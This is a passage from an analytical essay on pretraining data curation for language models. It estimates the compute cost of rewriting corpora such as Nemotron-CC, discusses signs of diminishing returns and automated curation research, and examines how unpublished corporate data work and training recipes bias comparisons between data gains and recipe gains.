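Rewriting is different, because a large model has to read and write every token. For Nemotron-CC the amount of compute can be estimated from the published token counts:

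1. A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, which is 2.4 × 10¹⁰ for the 12-billion-parameter rewriting model.
2. The model read the low-quality level once (402 billion tokens) and the high-quality level five times, once for each prompt (5 × 553 billion). That makes 3.2 trillion tokens, if every prompt covered the whole level.
3. It wrote about 1.9 trillion tokens. This is slightly too many, because the question-and-answer output includes copies of the original passages.
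4. The total of 5.0 trillion tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

The rewriting took as much compute as 2.5 training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, at 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs per run. If only the tokens written are counted, it took about as much as one run. The full rewriting took a sixth of the compute of the team's 15-trillion-token run, which used 7 × 10²³ FLOPs.

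Whether the rewriting was worthwhile depends on how much training the text supports. Replacing half the copies of good pages with rewritten versions raised the ten-test average by 0.9 points. The team's runs suggest that a tenfold increase in compute adds 4 to 6 points, so this gain is equivalent to using about 1.5 times the compute. Each 1-trillion-token run would then save about 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs, and five runs would save as much compute as the rewriting used. A single 15-trillion-token run would save about three times that amount. Anyone can download the published corpus for free, so the compute used to make it is spread over many more runs than Nvidia's own.

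Labor is much harder to measure. Author lists don't show how long anyone worked, and Guilherme Penedo led both RefinedWeb and FineWeb, so adding the lists together would count some people twice. In work on model training, the NanoGPT speedrun had 36 contributors and 77 records, but a list of records leaves out failed attempts.

The laboratories' totals are larger and less detailed. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI budgeted $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Neither source separates spending on data from spending on recipes.

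Payments to outside data suppliers are the one large spending figure that covers only data. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. But this spending includes reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice after pretraining, so it is weak evidence of the effort behind web corpora. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any public estimates of what laboratories spend on data, and suggest that outsiders could build partial estimates from the suppliers' accounts.

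### Signs of diminishing returns

The gains from new corpora grew at first, which suggests that researchers were not yet running out of ways to improve them. In the DCLM testbed, moving from C4 to RefinedWeb added roughly 0.85 doublings of efficiency in nearly four years, and moving from RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline, which used a trained filter, added roughly 1.6 in one year.

The gains since then look smaller, though the measurements are rougher. The high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC is worth perhaps 0.6 to 2 doublings over DCLM-Baseline. Ultra-FineWeb scored 1.3 points above FineWeb-Edu in its builders' own test, and FineWeb-Mask scored 0.7% above the best competing selection. These comparisons used different tests and model sizes, so they can't establish a trend.

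Gains per release don't show the return on research effort, because the effort differs between releases. Raffel and colleagues compared C4 with one less-filtered version and a handful of other corpora. Five years later, the DCLM team ran hundreds of experiments. If one release took ten times as many experiments as an earlier one and produced the same gain, its return per experiment would be one-tenth as large.

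Returns on a single approach fall off quickly. FineWeb's long search for new rules raised the average score by about 1%, and Ultra-FineWeb's classifier improved when retrained once on its own output but not when retrained again. The larger gains came from changing the approach, first by replacing rules with trained filters and then by giving those filters better training examples. Nobody can predict how many such changes remain.

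Each team also builds on earlier ones, as Nvidia did when it reused DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's grading method. Some of Nemotron-CC's gain therefore comes from the 416 experiments behind DCLM, and dividing that gain by Nvidia's effort alone would overstate the return. Dividing by cumulative effort avoids this if the total includes work done inside companies, such as DeepMind's on the Gopher rules.

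The more serious argument for falling returns is that a filter can only choose among pages that exist. The best possible selection from a given crawl is better than the whole crawl by a fixed amount, however many people look for it. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly say that pretraining filtering seems to give a one-time boost. If a forecast cited by Chan and colleagues is right, new pages will not help much, because after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress.

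It is unclear how close today's filters are to that limit. DCLM's filter and the one that Mizrahi's team aimed at 39 tests chose largely different pages but scored almost the same on those tests. Both may have nearly reached the limit for a tenth of the web, or both may have missed the same better selection. On the ten tests that Mizrahi's team targeted separately, choosing pages to match the tests was worth another doubling over DCLM's filter, so a developer who knows exactly what the model has to do still has room to improve on that filter.

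Several recent projects add to the supply of text instead of selecting from it. Nvidia's team improved text extraction and also rewrote pages, and the rewriting turned less than 1 trillion tokens of source pages into 1.9 trillion. Ostendorff thinks each crawl misses good pages. Every 10 million of them would add about 12 billion tokens, at the average of 1,200 tokens a page in DCLM's raw pool.

Better extraction can recover a page's text only once, and a rewritten page adds no facts that the source lacked unless the rewriting model supplies them correctly. These methods can postpone the shortage of text, but for the supply to grow as steadily as computing hardware, developers would need text that does not come from existing pages. Cunningham and colleagues think data for the later stages of training is easier to expand, since developers can commission it and AI systems can help design it.

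### Automating the search for better data

Falling returns matter less if the research can be automated. Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements to pretraining corpora seem to be ones an automated researcher could find by testing alone, by changing the data, training a model and comparing scores. The DCLM testbed suits this approach because it keeps the training code constant and produces a score, and nothing in the work requires an unusual insight about neural networks.

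The Epoch AI post gives a second reason to expect data work to automate well. Much of the measured model-side progress came from designs that help only in larger training runs, so automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it. Better data depends less on scale, and Ho suggests that it might avoid this limit. Ho and Whitfill were less sure in 2025, writing that a runaway loop could be less likely if most software progress turns out to come from data, but that AI systems might also improve data by filtering it, checking it and writing more varied problems.

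If AI systems did this research, compute for the tests would become scarcer than labor long before the automated workforce reached 1 million. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of at least 2 million human researchers on its existing chips once AI systems reach expert level. If 1 million of them each ran one DCLM experiment a day at the smallest scale, which takes 26 H100 hours, they would need nearly 1.1 million H100s running around the clock. With Ultra-FineWeb's faster test of a candidate text, which takes 110 H100 hours, they would need 4.6 million.

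Better predictions from small runs would ease this limit, and curation has an advantage over many fields here because small runs in the DCLM testbed predicted the larger ones fairly well. But an automated search through thousands of small runs would pick whatever works best for small models, so it would find many filters like FineWeb-Edu's, which lost its lead in larger runs.

Language models already do much of the work of curation, such as grading, rewriting and editing pages, but people designed these methods and decided what to test.

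Evidence from 2026 that AI systems can also do the research covers AI development in general, not curation specifically. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that its models complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which an April 2026 model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. They also report that current models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but do badly on complex debugging.

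Choosing a filter's threshold is an optimization problem that current systems can probably solve. Explaining why FineWeb's deduplication across all crawls had failed was more like debugging, because the team first had to guess that the text it had discarded might be better than the text it had kept.

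## What unpublished recipes do to the comparison

Patel and Han derived their figures, a twelvefold saving from data and a 3.7-fold saving from recipes, from published work. The companies that train the strongest models keep much of their work private, and most of them disclose less about their training text than about their model designs. The real lead of data over recipes is larger than these figures suggest if private data work is further ahead of the public record than private recipes are, and smaller, or possibly even reversed, if private recipes are further ahead.

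### What developers disclose

An open-weight model's developer publishes its weights, or trained parameters. This also reveals the architecture, since running the weights requires knowing how the layers fit together, but it doesn't reveal which pages the model trained on. A few companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also describe their training methods at length, but developers rarely say much about the training text beyond its size.

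Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria for pretraining documentation. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both authors checked every entry. The 14 releases with open data and code met 16.1 criteria on average, and the 27 open-weight releases met 5.2.

| Criterion | Open-weight releases that met it (of 27) |
|---|---|
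| Size of the training data | 23 |
| Purpose of the data processing | 14 |
| Methods of data processing | 10 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 |
| Mix of languages | 2 |
| Which public datasets the developer used | 1 |
| Mix of subjects | 0 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 |
| Access to the training code | 0 |

The criteria are strict, and partial information often earns no credit. None of the 14 fully open releases met the language criterion either.

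The last row shows that recipes are only partly public too. According to *Instella* (2025), most open-weight developers withhold their optimization settings along with their datasets. In the DCLM testbed, tuning one such setting, the learning rate, raised the CORE score by about three points. According to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek withhold details including the proportions of their data mixtures.

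Disclosure has also declined in some model families. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports give only broad categories. Islam and Zaman's scores for DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases, and those for Microsoft's Phi models fell from 9 to 3. But Microsoft's technical report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model gives an unusually thorough account of how the team collected, cleaned and mixed 30 trillion tokens, according to the blog summary *MAI-Thinking-1*.

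If a company doesn't release a model's weights, it keeps the architecture secret as well. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without the weights, and *Life After Llama* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

### DCLM against Llama 3

Comparisons between an open dataset and a closed one therefore have to use finished models. Li and colleagues compared their largest DCLM model with several whose developers kept the training text private. The compute column below uses the 6ND estimate.

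| Model | Training tokens | FLOPs | CORE | MMLU | Average of 53 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 6.9 billion parameters | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 57.1 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 57.6 | 66.2 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 8B (Google) | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 57.8 | 64.3 | 44.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |

The DCLM model nearly matched Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. For several reasons, 6.6 should not be read as the compute multiplier of DCLM's text over Meta's, though it would be a fair estimate if the two models had shared a recipe.

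Meta used compute inefficiently by training Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 380 for the DCLM model and 20 under the Chinchilla rule. By DeepMind's loss formula, a larger model trained by the Chinchilla rule would reach Llama 3 8B's loss with about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs instead of 7.2 × 10²³. The same change would save only about 5% of the DCLM model's compute. Correcting both runs reduces the ratio of Llama 3 8B's compute to the DCLM model's from 6.6 to about 4, although the formula may not hold for runs this long.

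Li's team also trained the DCLM model on more than DCLM-Baseline, adding a code corpus and a mathematics corpus. They ended training with two separate phases on a mixture of 30% mathematics and 70% web text that had been filtered more strictly. They averaged the parameters of the two resulting models (a model soup), then trained for another 100 billion tokens so the model could handle longer passages. Some of these steps belong to the recipe and some to the data, and the final score doesn't separate their effects.

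The estimated saving depends just as much on which model is used for comparison. Gemma 8B used 2.7 times the compute of the DCLM model and scored slightly higher on CORE and MMLU, so a comparison with Gemma gives less than half the saving. With both trained on 15 trillion tokens, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model only matched Llama 3.1 8B on average, and open web text made up nearly half of the Nvidia model's training data.

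CORE and MMLU also leave out much of what Meta wanted its model to do. A company training a general-purpose model has to use some of its tokens for code and mathematics, where the DCLM models are weak. Using tokens this way makes the company's web text look less efficient on tests of general knowledge.

### Gopher and the models trained on The Pile

A closed model came out ahead in another comparison, which a reader posted in a comment on Byrnes's essay about algorithmic progress. The reader plotted scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, for three model families, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 needed about a tenth of the compute to reach the same scores as EleutherAI's Pythia models and Cerebras's Cerebras-GPT models, both from 2023. Gopher was also at a disadvantage because DeepMind had sized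 it by Kaplan's rule, which Chinchilla later corrected.

The reader took this as evidence that Gopher's lead came from algorithms. None of the three developers had trained on a stronger model's output or tailored their text to benchmarks, and the lead was as large as many estimates of the gain from data. But the reader found no technique in the Gopher paper that would explain it.

Byrnes replied that the training text could explain it. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT both trained on The Pile, which has about 0.1 terabytes of books. Gopher trained on MassiveText, DeepMind's private corpus, which has 2.1 terabytes of text from 4 million books, and books made up 27% of Gopher's training data. MassiveText also has 2.7 terabytes of news, while The Pile has only the news that appeared in general web pages. Byrnes supposes that Google's book-scanning and news services supplied much of this text.

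He considers a hidden technique equally possible, such as better-tuned settings that DeepMind never described, but he thinks the dates slightly favor data as the explanation. The Pythia and Cerebras-GPT teams had two more years of public research on recipes to draw on, and their models still lost. The reader answered that neither team had made an obvious mistake, but both were behind the DeepMind of 2021.

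Experiments on public data offer some evidence. In the RefinedWeb team's common-sense tests, models trained on web text alone beat those trained on The Pile. But Mizrahi's team found that DCLM's trained filter improved HellaSwag results only as much as using 1.2 times the compute. If data explains Gopher's tenfold lead, the cause is probably the mixture of sources rather than better filtering of web pages. A direct test would train Pythia's recipe on MassiveText, but only DeepMind has that corpus.

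### Qwen3 and Llama 2

Millidge compares two open-weight models to argue that data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. He writes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, yet a model trained on unlimited text of the kind used for Llama 2 would need several orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. He concludes that almost all of the difference comes from Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the abilities that people test.

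This is an argument by elimination. Anyone can check the claim about architecture against the published weights, but Alibaba has not released Qwen3's training text, so outsiders can't check whether the text accounts for the rest of the gap. Different training settings, more tokens and better fine-tuning could each explain part of it.

Millidge concedes most of this. He says he is fairly sure from experience, but that he presents no detailed evidence and the argument is in theory "just vibes". To settle it, he proposes training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on each year's text at a fixed compute budget. Patel and Han's grid comes close to this design, but its 2025 text is Ultra-FineWeb rather than a private mixture like Qwen3's.

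He also concedes that "better" data partly means data aimed at benchmarks. He says Qwen3's developers gave it large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. Li and colleagues' scores for the earlier Qwen-2 7B are consistent with this. That model beat Llama 2 7B by 8.3 points on CORE and by 26.1 on MMLU. At the slopes measured in the DCLM runs (10.6 CORE points and about 12 MMLU points per tenfold increase in compute), the CORE gap is equivalent to about 6 times the compute and the MMLU gap to about 150 times, so the estimated multiplier depends heavily on the test. Both figures also include any difference in compute between the two models, which can't be separated out because Alibaba's token count for Qwen-2 is unknown.

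### Estimating the private advantage from scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used many models at once. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, and fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + 0.79·log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, C is the training compute, δ is an effect shared by all models of the same period, ν is the developer's effect, and ε is the residual for the individual model. Effects convert to compute factors as usual, so a developer's factor is 10^(ν/0.79).

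Relative to small developers, Microsoft's factor was 60.5 and DeepSeek's was 2.3. With the same compute, a factor of 60.5 raises a score from 30% to 64%. The Phi models probably account for much of Microsoft's advantage. Microsoft trained them partly on text written by larger models, and training on textbook-like text helps on MMLU-Pro. C doesn't include the compute used to write that text. DeepSeek is known for its strength in architecture, so its small factor is at least consistent with data mattering more than architecture on this test. But Mertens and colleagues define the developer effect to include datasets, fine-tuning, teacher models and engineering, so they can't tell which of these produced either number.

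Between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, their shared effect was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year. Patel and Han measured 1.57-fold a year for public data and recipes together. The larger figure includes gains from fine-tuning and other work after pretraining, so secret pretraining progress doesn't account for all of the difference.

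They also found that models from the same developer differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. That spread is larger than the twelvefold saving from six years of public data work, which is a good reason to distrust any conclusion drawn from comparing one open model with one closed model.

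Companies' own announcements raise the same difficulty. Meta said in April 2026 that it had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining with better architecture, optimization and data curation. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new recipe matched the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. At Patel and Han's joint rate, nine months of public progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.4. Meta may have started from a weak baseline, and it didn't report how much of the gain came from data and how much from the model.

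### The direction of each bias

The private work and the borrowed help behind these models distort the public comparison in different directions.

| Source of bias | Effect on the public comparison |
|---|---|
| Companies' private work on filtering and rewriting | Data gains look too small |
| Private and licensed text missing from open corpora | Data gains look too small, at least on some abilities |
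| Open filters that rely on stronger models | Curation alone gets too much credit |
| Private recipes, and public designs that the experiments omit | Recipe gains look too small |
| Vendors' comparisons of their own data | Data gains look too large |

Companies almost certainly do much private work on data. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, data teams at the leading companies routinely train small models to choose the training text for large ones. The company DatologyAI counted 69 authors on the data-related teams in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. It also says the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 report using rewritten text or gaining from it. Patel and Han did not test rewritten text on its own.

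Books are the best-documented private source. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a copyright case brought by thirteen authors, the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Meta's staff pressed for more books. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses before the company decided that licensing was too difficult. The judge explains that books are well written and stay consistent over great length, which helps a model handle long passages. These opinions and the proposed budget show that Meta valued books, but not how much compute books save.

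Some of the training data that developers don't publish can be recovered from a model's weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests how much of 200 books can be recovered from 14 models. For Chinua Achebe's novel *Things Fall Apart*, the share was 32% from Llama 3.1 70B, 14% from Qwen 2.5 72B, and only 0.2% from Pythia 12B. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which includes a large collection of copied books, so a low share doesn't prove that a developer left a book out.

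For a closed model, researchers can test only whether it recognizes a text. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on passages of books that were not public. AUROC is the chance that a test ranks a book the model could have trained on above one it could not, and guessing gives 0.5. The estimate is based on fewer than 30 books, but it stayed between 0.79 and 0.87 when the researchers left out one book at a time.

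Fewer papers measure what books add to a model. In *Stacked from One* (2026), models based on Llama 2 7B had worse perplexity when their continued pretraining left out Books3, the book collection in The Pile, but one of the three test sets consists of old books, which a model trained on books would predict better. On general benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that adding a mixture of books, Wikipedia, papers and code lowered DCLM-Baseline's CORE score. The lack of private books may therefore have little effect on the 12.0 measured on OLMES and matter more for long documents.

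Using stronger models to build datasets has the opposite effect. Llama 3 70B graded the pages for FineWeb-Edu, and language models wrote most of OpenHermes, the instruction dataset used as examples of text for DCLM's filter to keep. Training those models took large amounts of compute and private data. The DCLM experiments give a rough upper estimate of how much such models help. Replacing GPT-3's choice of text with OpenHermes and Reddit explanations as the filter's examples added 3.5 CORE points, equivalent to about 2.1 times the compute. Some of the gain came from the Reddit posts, which people wrote, so the models' share is probably smaller.

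The hidden recipe gains include published work that the experiments left out. The reader who raised the Gopher comparison counted more than 40 innovations since the ones Gundlach's team tested, including DeepSeek's compressed attention memory and its method of predicting several tokens at once. A member of Gundlach's team answered that the study stops in 2023 and that later work was outside its scope. OLMo 2, the newest recipe in Patel and Han's grid, uses neither a mixture of experts nor Muon. Patel and Han add that their method doesn't count better tokenizers or changes that make a finished model faster to run.

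### BeyondWeb and vendors' numbers

DatologyAI sells data curation, and the gains it reports are among the largest for any pretraining text. Its paper *BeyondWeb* describes a method of rewriting web pages into varied forms, such as questions with answers or text in a teaching style. The company trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over 14 benchmarks. The BeyondWeb model scored 63.7%, 7.1 points above RedPajama and 2.6 above a mixture that included the rewritten part of Nemotron-CC. It matched RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speedup, and the Nemotron mixture's after 66.2 billion, a 2.7-fold speedup.

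The comparison uses the same architecture for every dataset, and the company tuned its training settings only on RedPajama, which if anything favors the baseline. But BeyondWeb had an advantage in its source text, because it started from a high-quality subset of DCLM, while RedPajama is a weak corpus from 2023. In the DCLM testbed, DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over RedPajama was roughly 5, by the same arithmetic that gave 5.3 over C4. If that carried over, the source text would account for most of BeyondWeb's 7.7 multiplier and leave a factor of about 1.5 for the rewriting. The Nemotron comparison has a similar weakness, because 60% of that model's tokens came from RedPajama and 40% from Nvidia's rewritten text.

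DatologyAI's earlier post, *Technical Deep-Dive*, also reports a speedup of 7.7 over RedPajama, from curating RedPajama itself, and 3.4 over DCLM. Its largest models had 2.7 billion parameters. Dividing the two figures gives DCLM a speedup of only about 2.3 over RedPajama on the company's 15 benchmarks, half the testbed's figure. DatologyAI trained its filters on reference text in the same subjects as its tests. It acknowledges that matching text to benchmarks can produce a model that is worse in practice, and says that it limited the matching to avoid this. Independent teams would need the curated text to check this, and the company's business is selling the curation.

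### A worked correction

The missing factors can be put into Patel and Han's result as unknowns. Let h_d be the factor by which private data work in 2025 was ahead of Ultra-FineWeb, and h_r the factor by which the best recipes were ahead of OLMo 2. Let b be the part of the public data gain that really belongs to the stronger models that graded or wrote examples. Then

data saving = 12.0 × h_d / b

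recipe saving = 3.7 × h_r

and recipes come out ahead when

h_r > 3.24 × h_d / b

The calculation assumes companies had no private lead in 2019. That is roughly true for this series because the GPT-2 recipe is OpenAI's own and OpenWebText imitates the corpus OpenAI used with it. The values of h_d, b and h_r below are all assumptions.

| Hidden data factor h_d | Borrowed factor b | Hidden recipe factor h_r | Data saving | Recipe saving | Larger |
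|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.0 | 3.7 | Data |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 36 | 11.1 | Data |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 12.0 | 14.8 | Recipes |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 14.8 | Data |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 14.8 | Recipes |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 7.4 | Data |

If unpublished work hides equal factors for data and recipes, their order doesn't change. To reverse the order with b = 1, the hidden factor for recipes would have to be 3.24 times the one for data, which means the private lead in recipes would have to grow about 22% a year faster than the private lead in data for six years.

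A hidden recipe factor of 4 could come from known methods alone. A mixture-of-experts design and Muon are each worth about 2, so together they would give 4 if their gains multiplied, though combined gains seldom multiply in full. A hidden data factor of 1 is harder to defend. Rewriting half the copies of Nemotron-CC's good pages was worth about 1.5 times the compute by the estimate given earlier, and companies also have private data sources. With hidden factors of 1.5 for data and 4 for recipes, data stays slightly ahead, but any borrowed factor above about 1.2 reverses the order.

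Meta's tenfold gain gives another way to set the unknowns. If Llama 4 Maverick matched the public record on both data and recipes, an assumption that favors the public record, then h_d × h_r is 10. With b at 1, recipes would overtake data only if Meta's work on architecture and optimization contributed a factor of at least 5.7 and its work on data no more than 1.8. Meta has published only the total gain, not how it divides between the two.
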